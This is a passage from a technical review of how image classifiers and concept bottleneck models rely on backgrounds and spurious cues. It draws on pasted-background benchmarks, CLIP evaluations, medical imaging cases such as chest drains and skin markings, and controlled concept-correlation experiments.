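Mixed-Rand treats every wrong background alike. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, replaced it with a scale. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs, filled the gaps with software and labelled each background with the class of the missing object. They then pasted in new objects whose classes ranged from closely related to unrelated. For one classifier, the distance between classes *i* and *j* is

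D = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the weights that the classifier uses to score the two classes. The final scale averages the distances from ten classifiers, after putting them in common units.

Accuracy fell as the distance grew in all 35 pretrained models tested, by 9 to 19 points from the closest object-background pairings to the most distant. Measuring distance with a dictionary hierarchy or the class names gave different curves. The drop is an average, and accuracy rose with distance on some backgrounds, more often human settings such as roads and rooms than natural scenes.

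Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether backgrounds that are difficult for some models are also difficult for others. Li split 40 classifiers into two halves and used one half to find the hardest pairing of eight kinds of animals and vehicles with eight kinds of background, where each object had a different background. On new photographs, 14 classifiers from the other half averaged 43.7% on that pairing, compared with 50.3% on random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds.

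Using separate models and photographs matters because a search for difficult images also finds some that are difficult for other reasons, or only for the models used in the search. For example, Rubinstein and colleagues report an accuracy of only 17.6% for CLIP on the background images of ImageNet-D, but Li notes that this benchmark consists of generated images that several models had already misclassified.

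Most of the drop in accuracy in Li's experiment came from airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the half of the data used to choose the pairing, building backgrounds lowered accuracy on airplanes by 51 points compared with plain grey, while clouds lowered it by 4. No background changed accuracy on dogs by much more than two points. A single figure for a model's reliance on backgrounds doesn't show these differences.

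### How reliable the cue is, and when

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, studied whether the reliability of a cue early in training affects the rule a network ends up with. Their cue was an artificial texture instead of a background. In the experiments closest to ordinary photographs, they laid textures over images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave each class its own texture.

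The "cue precision" *p* is the share of training images in which the texture matches the label. With *K* classes, the texture carries this much information about the label, in bits:

I = log₂K + p·log₂p + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

With ten classes, the texture provides 0 bits of information about the label at *p* = 0.10, where it matches the class only by chance, about 1.7 bits at *p* = 0.75, and 3.3 bits at *p* = 1, where it determines the label. The researchers tested the models on "conflict" images, in which the object and the texture indicate different classes.

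The first experiments used simple classifiers trained on the outputs of fixed, mostly pretrained networks. Accuracy on conflict images was 56.9% at *p* = 0.10, 44.9% at 0.75 and 11.4% at 1. The steep fall between 0.75 and 1 is consistent with the idea that models learn to use the object from exceptions, because there are none at *p* = 1. Degrading the images did not help when the texture still indicated the label.

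To study timing, Park and colleagues trained whole networks in two stages. They varied *p* in the first stage and made the texture a highly reliable cue for every network in the second. After the first stage, networks trained at *p* = 0.10 got 30.5% of conflict images right and followed the texture on 6.8%, while networks trained at *p* = 0.75 got 8.8% right and followed the texture on 74.7%. After one pass through the second-stage data, this difference had almost disappeared, and the networks that started at *p* = 0.10 got 4.7% right and followed the texture on 82.7%. After 48 passes, all the networks followed the texture on essentially every conflict image.

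The early stage had a more lasting effect in a simpler task with artificial shapes. A small network first trained with random textures got 81.2% of conflict images right, compared with 5.6% after normal training. This is possibly because the shapes were easier to learn, whereas the CIFAR-10 networks recognised objects poorly even before the second stage. The second stage always used a reliable texture, so the experiment does not show whether later exceptions can undo an early shortcut. It does suggest that if the nature reserve starts with a network that ignores backgrounds and trains it further on photos of ducks that are nearly always on ponds, the network may start to rely on water.

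### What pasted backgrounds can establish

If a model's accuracy differs consistently when the same object is placed on two backgrounds, the change of background caused the difference. The comparison doesn't show which part of the scene mattered, such as its colour or texture. It also combines the benefit of a familiar background with the harm of a misleading one. In the ImageNet-9 table, accuracy on a black background is 5.8 points below Mixed-Same and 8.5 above Mixed-Rand, but these gaps separate the two effects only roughly, because a black background is itself unusual.

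Pasting can bias the result in either direction. A rough outline or the wrong lighting can make the object harder to recognise, which makes the background relatively more useful. Traces of the original background still point to the right class, so they can make the model seem less reliant on the background. Every test image in Waterbirds is pasted, so the gap between groups cannot come simply from comparing pasted images with natural photographs.

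Li checked for damage by pasting each object back onto its own surroundings. On the new photographs, this changed the number of correct answers by more than 8 out of 800 for six of the 20 held-out classifiers, and Li excluded those six. The check can miss some damage, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out. Bersch and colleagues instead adjusted statistically for the object's position and size and for the overall difficulty of each background and cut-out, which reduced the average decline from 14.5 to 9.9 points. Adjusting for visible edges as well made almost no difference. These controls cannot remove every problem, since a truck on the open sea may also have an implausible size or viewpoint. Photographs of animals in unusual places, such as those in the CounterAnimal dataset, avoid pasting but no longer keep the object the same.

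Two-class tasks can exaggerate reliance on the background. In Waterbirds, recognising the water is nearly enough to classify the bird, whereas in a task with 200 species, a lake would leave many candidates. Bersch and colleagues tested six models on backgrounds alone with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found an average accuracy of 13.3%, which is far above chance but too low to replace recognising the object. Splitting the ImageNet-9 classes had only a small effect, which shows that more classes do not remove the problem. Researchers can also build a strong background cue into a dataset with many classes. TravelingBirds, which is used to test concept bottleneck models, keeps all 200 CUB species but gives each its own kind of background in training.

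None of these experiments measures how common such failures are in practice, because the researchers chose how often each object would appear on each background. Researchers can use pasted images to help estimate how often a model misclassifies water birds on land, but to learn how common such birds are, they need photographs taken where the model will be used.

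## Evidence from models trained on natural photographs and medical scans

Unedited images can show how much models depend on backgrounds when nobody deliberately introduced the correlation, but the images usually differ in more than their backgrounds. A polar bear on grass, for example, may also be thinner, dirtier or further away than one on snow.

### CounterAnimal

In images made by pasting an object onto a background, CLIP does better when the background is familiar. Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, report that CLIP recognised 88.3% of the water birds in the Waterbirds dataset when the background was water and 70.1% when it was land. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built CounterAnimal to test CLIP on 13,100 unedited photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

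The researchers downloaded recent photographs from iNaturalist, a platform for sharing wildlife sightings, and discarded those in which the animal was unclear or mostly hidden. They labelled the rest by background, such as snow, grass or sky. One CLIP model then classified each photograph by choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 class names. For each animal, the photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the "hard" group. They kept only animals for which accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds.

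This CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees. Its overall accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy photographs to 37.0% on the hard ones. This 30-point drop is inflated because the researchers chose the easy and hard groups after seeing the model's results, so chance differences between backgrounds also widened the gap. Twenty other CLIP models had smaller drops, from 9 to 24 points. Their results are better evidence that the hard photographs are harder for CLIP models in general, but they don't show why.

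Wang and colleagues attribute the drops to backgrounds. They conclude that models trained on ImageNet labels are more robust to these backgrounds, since their accuracy fell by only 8 to 20 points. With one common architecture, the drop was 10 points for the ImageNet model and 14 to 21 for CLIP models. But the hard group contains photographs that a CLIP model did badly on, so models that make different mistakes from that one have an advantage. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about older tests, which researchers had built around the weaknesses of ImageNet models.

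Comparisons among CLIP models are fairer. Larger models generally had smaller drops, and so did models trained on carefully filtered data. One large architecture lost about 10 points when trained on filtered data and 15 to 18 when trained on less filtered data. Adding more unfiltered data did not reliably help.

Some of the drop probably comes from how the bird appears rather than from the background. A vulture in the sky usually has its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden by branches. A model that ignored backgrounds completely could still be less accurate on vultures in trees.

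### Where the errors come from

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to separate background errors from the rest by finding which part of each photograph had led CLIP to the wrong label. The CLIP models they studied divide an image into small square patches and represent each patch as a vector. The network then updates these vectors through attention, an operation that lets each one take in information from the others, and combines them into a single vector for the whole image. The method has four steps:

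1. Sort the patches into clusters with similar vectors, for example seven. One cluster might cover a bird and another the water around it.
2. Block attention to one cluster in every layer, so that its patches can no longer contribute to the vector for the whole image.
3. Measure how far the similarity between the image and the class name falls. If the similarity is *s* at first and *s*ₖ with cluster *k* blocked, the drop is Δₖ = *s* − *s*ₖ.
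4. Divide each drop by the sum of all the drops to get the cluster's weight, and colour the image by these weights to make a heatmap.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "water ouzel", a small bird that lives along streams. Blocking the bird lowers the similarity by 0.03, blocking the water by 0.06 and blocking the rocks by 0.01. The label is correct, but it depends mostly on the water, which has a weight of 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the bird.

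To check the heatmaps, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the highest-weighted pixels with noise, a few at a time. As they did so, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet averaged about 18% with the new method's heatmaps and 25% with those from the best existing method. The new heatmaps therefore highlighted regions that mattered more to the predictions.

They then applied it to the errors of one CLIP model on CounterAnimal. For each error, they made a heatmap for the wrong label the model had chosen and used a separate segmentation model to outline the object. If the heatmap fell mainly on the background, they counted the error as background-driven. For the other errors, they asked the language model GPT-4o whether the true class and the predicted class look alike.

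The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. The background caused a similar share of the errors in each group, 6.2% for easy photographs and 7.3% for hard ones. Background errors thus affected about 2.0% of all easy photographs and 3.4% of all hard ones, and by this count they account for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rates. Confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, made up 60.4% of errors.

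### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues also built a benchmark, COVAR, in which the same object appears on many backgrounds. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used Emu2, an image-generating model, to place each object in 20 settings, including a desert, a living room and a crowded market. The same CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower on the resulting 33,000 images than on the original photographs. It fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels, but hardly at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes.

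Background-driven errors would explain less than a third of this 23.8-point drop, even if none of them had occurred on the original photographs. The model was wrong on 47.8% of the edited images, and 15.6% of those errors were classified as background-driven from the heatmaps, which is about 7.5% of the images. Either the editing made the objects themselves harder to recognise, or the heatmaps miss some of the background's influence.

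Both are likely. The researchers told Emu2 to edit only the background and keep the object intact, but a generator that redraws an image can still change an animal's texture, markings or outline. Small changes would matter most for animals such as lizards, which have many lookalikes among the ImageNet classes. The comparison with the original photographs also includes any general damage from editing. Generating a new version of each object's usual background would measure that damage, much as Mixed-Same does for pasting in ImageNet-9.

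The heatmaps can fail to show the background's influence because they show what contributes to the similarity to one label, whereas a classifier picks the label with the highest similarity. For example, a photograph of a jaguar on open grassland might have the following contributions to its similarity scores.

| Region (invented numbers) | "Jaguar" | "Cheetah" |
|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.200 | 0.197 |
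| Grassland | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| Total | 0.210 | 0.213 |

The model predicts "cheetah". The animal accounts for 92% of that score, so the method would classify the error as a confusion between similar animals. But without the grassland, the model would have predicted "jaguar". When two classes look alike, even a weak background cue can change the prediction.

The two accounts of CounterAnimal can therefore both be partly right. Most errors may be confusions between similar animals, while an unusual background makes some of those confusions more likely. Rubinstein and colleagues found that replacing the background with grey reduced the gap from 15.0 to 8.5 points for another CLIP model, which also suggests that the background explains only part of the gap.

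COVAR also includes images in which the objects are up to eight times smaller. On these, the first CLIP model's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of background-driven errors rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. All 18 models tested had a higher share of these errors on the smaller objects than on full-size ones. This is consistent with models using the background more when less of the object's detail is visible, but a smaller object also leaves room for more generated scenery, which may contain misleading details.

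### Cues that are not scenery

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) looked for unexpected cues inside CLIP without assuming that the cues would be backgrounds. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each of CLIP's internal vectors as a sum of a few learned directions, in this case at most 64 out of 30,000. Each direction is called a component, and the photographs that activate it most strongly suggest what it represents.

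A component can be active without affecting the prediction, so Dreyer and colleagues also estimated how much each one contributed. If *a* is a component's activation and *y* is the similarity between the image and a class name, its contribution is approximately

*a* · ∂*y*/∂*a*

This estimates how much the similarity would fall if the component were set to zero. The researchers then looked for images that CLIP confidently matched with the wrong class. They flagged a component if its contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for real members of the class, and inspected the flagged components by hand.

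The researchers found over 220 failures, which came from words with two meanings (such as "crane"), compound names (such as "Egyptian cat"), text visible in the image, or spurious visual correlations. Many of CLIP's confident mistakes therefore have causes that a new background would not remove. Because the researchers were searching for failures, the total does not measure how often CLIP fails in ordinary use.

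Some cues are invisible to people. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that how similar two images are inside a vision model depends partly on which camera took them and how software compressed the files. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in *Invisible Shortcuts*. They suspected that traces of the camera help predict a photograph's subject because people photograph and process some subjects in characteristic ways. In a large collection of internet images, for example, football photographs tended to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

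In one experiment, researchers compressed ImageNet's training images with 22 different settings. They assigned each class a setting and varied how often its images used that setting instead of a random one. Networks became more sensitive to compression as the correlation between setting and class grew stronger, and they also got better at detecting other traces, such as resizing and the make of camera. When the setting was unrelated to the class, networks detected compression at close to chance level, and less well than networks trained on the original ImageNet images. This suggests that the original dataset already contains a weak correlation between compression and class.

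To test whether the traces affect recognition, Stojnić and colleagues classified test images by comparing them with labelled examples. In one condition, the examples of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all other examples had a different one. In the other condition, they reversed this. If compression did not affect a model's predictions, its accuracy would be the same in both conditions. The difference in accuracy grew as the correlation in training became stronger.

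In another experiment, CLIP-style networks were trained on three sets of 6.4 million internet images, which differed in how strongly camera settings predicted the subject. The camera interfered most with recognition in the networks trained on the set with the strongest correlation. Cameras leave traces on the subject as well as the background, so removing the background would not eliminate them. A heatmap that highlights the subject therefore cannot show whether the model is using the subject's shape or these traces.

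### Background patches in farm photographs

Another approach is to show a trained model only a fragment of the image. In *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (2026) trained four networks on each of eight plant datasets, most of them about weeds or crop diseases. They then tested the networks on 20-by-20-pixel squares cut from the corners and centre of each image and enlarged to full size. Average accuracy on these squares was above chance for six of the eight datasets. The table shows the four with the largest effects.

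| Dataset | Guessing | Whole images | Patches | Patches, with equal numbers per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% | Above guessing for two of four networks |
| DeepWeeds | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% | About the same as guessing |
| OpenSprayer | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% | Above guessing for all four networks |
| Cassava | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% | Mixed |

The other columns should be read alongside the last one, because if half of a dataset's images belong to one class, a network that gives every patch that label is right half the time without using the background. When Dalal and colleagues tested DeepWeeds with equal numbers of images per class, the effect disappeared. On WeedCrop, two networks scored exactly what they would have by giving every patch the same label, even though patch accuracy had seemed almost as high as accuracy on whole images.

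OpenSprayer is the most convincing case, because all four networks stayed well above chance after balancing. However, some patches may contain part of a plant, particularly those from the centre. The test shows that the network has learned a link between the patch and the label. It does not measure how much the network relies on the background when the whole plant is visible, and the plant might then override that link.

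A cue's presence in the data doesn't show that a network has learned to use it. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, 2026) cites an earlier experiment on PlantVillage, a collection of leaf photographs. A model trained on only eight background pixels from each image reached 49% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing, so the background contains a lot of information about the disease. Yet the networks that Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues trained on whole PlantVillage images scored only 12.9% on enlarged background patches, compared with 6.7% for guessing in their version of the dataset. These networks may have relied mostly on the leaves, or they may have failed to recognise the background once it was enlarged.

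### Objects that usually appear together

Multimodal chat models, which combine an image encoder with a language model, can make a related mistake by reporting objects that are not in the picture. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) gives the example of a model that described chairs and a coffee cup because the picture showed a dining table. The paper argues that objects that often occur together in the training data end up with similar internal representations, so a picture of one makes the model more likely to mention the other.

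In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Yifan Li and colleagues (2023) asked chat models yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects were in a photograph. Some of the absent objects were chosen at random, some were common throughout the dataset, and some often appeared alongside the objects in that photograph. InstructBLIP, one of the better models they tested, wrongly answered "yes" for about 18% of the random objects, 30% of the common ones and 51% of the co-occurring ones. Current models are much stronger, so these rates are out of date, but the pattern is what we would expect if the models were using co-occurrence. Part of the increase may come from how common the objects are, since co-occurring objects are often common too.

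The mistake could start in the image encoder or in the language model, which has also learned from text that tables go with chairs. *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the chat model LLaVA wrongly reported a bench in a photograph of a skateboarder. A linear probe found "bench" in the model's representation of some image patches before the model wrote its answer. This suggests that the error began with the image, but it is a single example, and a probe shows only that the information could be decoded.

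Researchers can also build harder tests around such expectations. For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), a language model wrote tasks that mention a plausible but missing object, such as a frying pan when the picture shows an empty stove. If a model responds as though the pan were there, both the request and the kitchen scene have contributed to the error, so these tasks measure the combined effect of the two.

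### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

In medicine, a cue can appear alongside a disease because it is part of the treatment. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. On an X-ray, the tube can be much easier to see than the faint edge of the lung. The tube is also strong evidence of a pneumothorax, because a doctor has usually diagnosed one before inserting it.

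A model that detects the chest drain used to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) can score well on hospital records while being least useful for the patients who need it most, those whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) examined this in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They trained a network on a large public collection of chest X-rays and had a radiologist record which test patients with a pneumothorax had a drain.

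They measured performance by the AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.87 for all pneumothorax cases, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without one.

These figures show that the network does worse on untreated patients, which is reason enough not to use it to find missed cases. They do not prove that it relied on the drain. Doctors are more likely to insert a drain when the collapse is large, and a large collapse is easier to detect, so a network that did not use drains might also do better on treated patients. Comparing patients with collapses of the same size would help, but they could still differ in other ways, such as their position or the other tubes and wires in the image. A more direct test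 would be to erase the drain from an X-ray, or add one, and see whether the network's score changes.

The drain can also make concept explanations misleading. A model with separate scores for "chest drain" and "visible lung edge" could compute both from the drain, because drains and visible lung edges usually appear together in the training data. A doctor would then see an explanation that refers to the lung even though the model had used the drain.

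### Ink and redness in skin images

Researchers have tested surgical markings in a way that is missing for the drains. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019, *JAMA Dermatology*) gave a commercial network images of 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink markings.

| Images | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles wrongly flagged |
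|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 17 of 107 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 58 of 107 |
| Cropped to remove the ink | 23 of 23 | 3 of 107 |

The moles were the same, so differences between patients cannot explain the extra false alarms. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, probably because doctors had marked melanomas more often than harmless moles in its training images. The AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, so the network still ranked most melanomas above most harmless moles. The main problem was that the ink pushed many harmless moles over the threshold for a warning. The network did better on the cropped images than on the unmarked ones, which suggests that other parts of the surrounding skin also caused errors, or that enlarging the mole helped.

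Dreyer and colleagues found a subtler cue when they trained a linear classifier on the image vectors of a CLIP model for skin lesions. One of the components that contributed most to the answer "not melanoma" represented a red hue in the background. Making images redder shifted the classifier towards "not melanoma" for both groups, so accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions.

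Here changing the colour changed the predictions, but some of the effect may not be spurious. Redness within a lesion can be a real sign of some melanomas, and tinting the whole image changes the lesion as well as the skin around it. Ink is a cleaner test because it lies beside the mole and leaves the mole's appearance unchanged.

### Traces of the hospital

X-rays also contain traces of where they were taken, such as the style of the letters that mark the patient's left and right sides. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied the consequences in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, using about 158,000 X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University.

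A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was right more than 99.9% of the time for both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Because the two hospitals had such different rates of pneumonia, the source of an X-ray is a powerful shortcut for predicting the disease. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A network trained to detect pneumonia on the same data had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

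The near-perfect identification shows only that the hospital can be determined from the image, and the lower score in Indiana could come from different patients or different ways of recording the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues therefore also varied how strongly the hospital was correlated with pneumonia, selecting training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at Mount Sinai and the NIH or ten times as common at one of them. With the tenfold difference, performance improved on new patients from the same two hospitals but not on patients from Indiana. This is much stronger evidence that the networks were using the hospital to predict pneumonia.

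Tissue images may contain similar traces. According to Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi, an earlier study tested networks on thirteen cancer pathology datasets and found up to 93% accuracy on background regions with no clinical content. As with the weed photographs, this accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how common each class was.

Removing every trace of the equipment would not necessarily improve a model, because the type of machine can indicate how sick a patient is. Hospitals often use portable X-ray machines for patients who are too ill to walk to the radiology department. Whether a model should use this information depends on whether the hospital deploying it follows the same practice, which cannot be determined from the images alone.

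## Experiments on concept bottleneck models with controlled correlations

Researchers who build their own training set can control how often a background appears with a species, or one concept with another, and then remove that correlation from the test images. With concept bottleneck models (CBMs), such experiments can check both the predicted label and the concept scores used to predict it.

### When every species changes its background

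Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds to find out whether a bottleneck makes a model rely less on the background. They cut the birds out of CUB's photographs and placed each of the 200 species in its own kind of scene for training. For testing, they shuffled the scenes among the species. Black-billed cuckoos, for example, appeared on forest paths in training and in coffee shops in testing.

| Model | Birds mislabelled, original CUB | Birds mislabelled, TravelingBirds | Concept scores wrong, TravelingBirds |
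|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 7.2% |

The standard network was the most accurate model on the original photographs and the least accurate on TravelingBirds, where its error rate was 13 to 15 percentage points higher than those of the bottleneck models. Comparing models on the same dataset is more reliable than comparing results across the two datasets, because the TravelingBirds images differ from the originals not only in their backgrounds but also in that the birds were cut out and pasted in.

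Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to species sharing concepts. Suppose that 20 of the 200 species have black wings and that all species are equally common. Each species has a correlation of 1 with its own scene, but "black wings" has a correlation of only about 0.21 with any one of the 20 scenes in which it appears, so no single scene is a good cue for the concept.

However, the scenes together still determine every concept in the training data, because all birds of a species share the same concept values. A network could therefore learn "black wings" as a list of 20 kinds of scene. That rule is more complicated than linking one species to one scene, and research on simplicity bias suggests that training is less likely to find it. But the background still affected the bottleneck models. They mislabelled almost half the birds, and about eight of the 112 concept scores were wrong for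 an average bird, compared with fewer than four on the original photographs.

Koh and colleagues warn that the result depends on the concepts and on how the images change, and they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help. For example, the nature reserve's task has only two classes. If "webbed feet" occurs in nearly all water birds and in no land birds, the concept is about as strongly correlated with ponds as the label is, so a bottleneck would have little advantage.

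A bottleneck can also do worse than a direct classifier. In *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) tested a post-hoc CBM and distinguished low-level changes, such as added noise, from changes in visible content, such as replacing the water behind a bird with land. When the content changed, the post-hoc CBM lost more accuracy than two classifiers that used the same network's image vectors directly.

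The mathematics of a post-hoc CBM makes this less surprising. If φ(x) is the network's vector for an image, the rows of *C* are the concept vectors, and *W* and *b* are the weights and offsets of the label predictor, the class scores are

W · C · φ(x) + b

Multiplying *W* by *C* gives a single matrix, so the model is still a linear classifier on φ(x), restricted to the directions in *C*. If those directions mix the bird with its surroundings, the concept scores do too. The concept list may also include scenery such as "grass" or "beach", which the label predictor can then use as explicit background cues. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), people or a language model flag such concepts so that developers can remove them.

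### When two concepts always appear together

A concept predictor trained only on concept labels can still use cues other than the concept itself. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background, which the predictor can then use as evidence for wings. The predictor can also use another concept in this way.

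In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) trained networks to report which shapes were present in computer-generated scenes, without any further label. Each image contained two to four solid shapes with random sizes, colours and materials. The six concepts were cube, sphere, cylinder, cone, torus (a ring) and icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). In each of 15 datasets, a different pair of shapes had a correlation of 1, so every training image contained both or neither. The researchers then tested the networks on images in which all six shapes varied independently.

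| Shapes that always appeared together | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | 142.6% |
| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% | 144.0% |
| Cone and icosphere | 87.1% | 57.8% | 144.9% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | 144.5% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% | 144.5% |

When the torus was paired with the icosphere, the networks learned the torus and used it to answer both questions. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that the networks usually relied on the torus or cone because these shapes are distinctive and easy to learn. With other pairs, such as the sphere and icosphere, the networks partly learned each shape.

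The two accuracies add up to between 142.6% and 146.2% in all 15 pairs because the two concepts have identical labels in training, which pushes both outputs towards the same answer. That answer can be right for both concepts when a test image contains both shapes or neither, but it is right for exactly one when the image contains only one of the two. If each test image contains two, three or four different shapes drawn at random, about 44% of images contain both shapes or neither, so the accuracies should add up to about 144%. This also explains how accuracy on the icosphere could fall below 50%.

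The labels did not distinguish the two concepts, so no training procedure could have avoided this loss without outside information about what the concept names mean. The experiments with weaker correlations are therefore more informative about how networks learn.

When the researchers varied the correlation between torus and icosphere, accuracy on the torus stayed high. Accuracy on the icosphere began to fall at a correlation of about 0.9, or at lower correlations with smaller training sets. If each shape appears in half the images and the correlation is *r*, the share of images containing only one of the two is (1 − r)/2. At a correlation of 0.9, about 500 of 10,000 images contain only one of the shapes, compared with about 100 of 2,000. Heidemann and colleagues think that the number of such images matters, as well as their share. The icosphere was also harder to learn than the torus when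 the two were uncorrelated, so it needed more examples even then.

The usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem. The researchers looked closely at a model trained on half the data with a correlation of 0.89. Its accuracy on the icosphere looked good on test images with the same correlation, because the torus was still a reliable cue there. Three other checks did expose the weakness:

- The researchers removed the icosphere from the scene and recorded whether the model still reported one.
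- They checked whether the brightest point of a heatmap fell on the icosphere.
- They compared accuracy on images that contained both shapes or neither with accuracy on images that contained only one.

Correlation between two concepts could also lower accuracy on a third. When cubes and toruses always appeared together, the networks failed to learn cubes, and accuracy on cylinders fell to 77.2% although cylinders were not correlated with anything. Cubes and cylinders probably share visual features, so a network that has not learned cubes lacks features it needs for cylinders. Training a separate network for each concept raised accuracy on cylinders by 21 points, but did not solve the problem for the correlated pair.

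### Bird attributes, traffic signs and a remedy

Researchers cannot generate the missing combinations in real datasets, so Heidemann and colleagues used the third check on CUB, comparing about 5,100 pairs of attributes. For strongly correlated pairs, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown, concept accuracy was lower on birds that had only one of the two. For pairs that rarely appear together, accuracy was lower on birds that had both or neither. The gap was largest for correlations close to 1 and −1, as we would expect if the networks used one attribute to predict the other. People may also find birds with unusual combinations harder to label, which could explain some of the gap.

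When the researchers also edited a photograph to remove a bird's bill, the model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. For two of these three concepts, confidence stayed high after they removed the whole head. The scores for this photograph plainly did not come from the bill, but one photograph is not enough to show how often this happens.

Heidemann and colleagues defined 43 concepts for traffic signs, covering colours, shapes, numbers and symbols. Only 18 of the 903 possible pairs had enough images for the comparison, because many concepts appear on just one type of sign. Of these pairs, the digits "1" and "2" were the most strongly correlated (0.64). Accuracy on "2" was lower on signs with only one of the digits, which suggests that the networks used the "1" to recognise the "2". But erasing the "1" did not change the score for either digit, while erasing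 the "2" changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the networks also used other features of the signs. Comparing concepts two at a time would miss these features.

The proposed remedy multiplies the training loss by *w* on every image that contains only one concept of a correlated pair. At a correlation of 0.94, these exceptions make up about 3% of the images, and setting *w* to 14 raises their share of the total weight to about 30%.

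| Concept and its partner | Correlation | Without weighting | With weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube, with cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Icosphere, with torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Cube, with cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

These are accuracies on uncorrelated test images, from separate networks for each concept. The method needs some exceptions to the correlation, so it cannot help when the correlation is 1. It is also harder to apply to the bird photographs in CUB, because the 112 attributes form 6,216 pairs and a photograph can be an exception for one pair and typical for another. The weights used to get these accuracies ranged from 12 to 18, and a developer without uncorrelated images would have difficulty choosing among them. Heidemann and colleagues present the method as a first result for a single correlated pair.

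### Three measures of locality

The label predictor in a CBM is usually easy to inspect, but the concept predictor is an ordinary neural network. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes this as a limitation of all CBMs, because researchers still lack a systematic way to tell whether a concept score relies on spurious correlations.

Raman and colleagues proposed three measures of locality. Let gⱼ(x) be the score, between 0 and 1, for concept *j* in image *x*. Let *k* be the number of concepts, and let Rⱼ be the region of the image that shows concept *j*.

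**Adversarial changes.** An algorithm alters the pixels outside Rⱼ in whatever way changes the score most, leaving the region itself untouched. The measure averages the largest change over all concepts:

(1/k) · Σⱼ max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|, where x′ is any image identical to *x* inside Rⱼ

Raman and colleagues call this "locality leakage", but it is separate from leakage in the sense of extra information about the label.

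**Exchanging images.** The formula is the same, but x′ must now be another image from the dataset in which concept *j* has the same true value. This avoids artificial inputs, but the pixels that show the concept may change even though its label doesn't. A high value can therefore come from an ordinary mistake on one difficult photograph.

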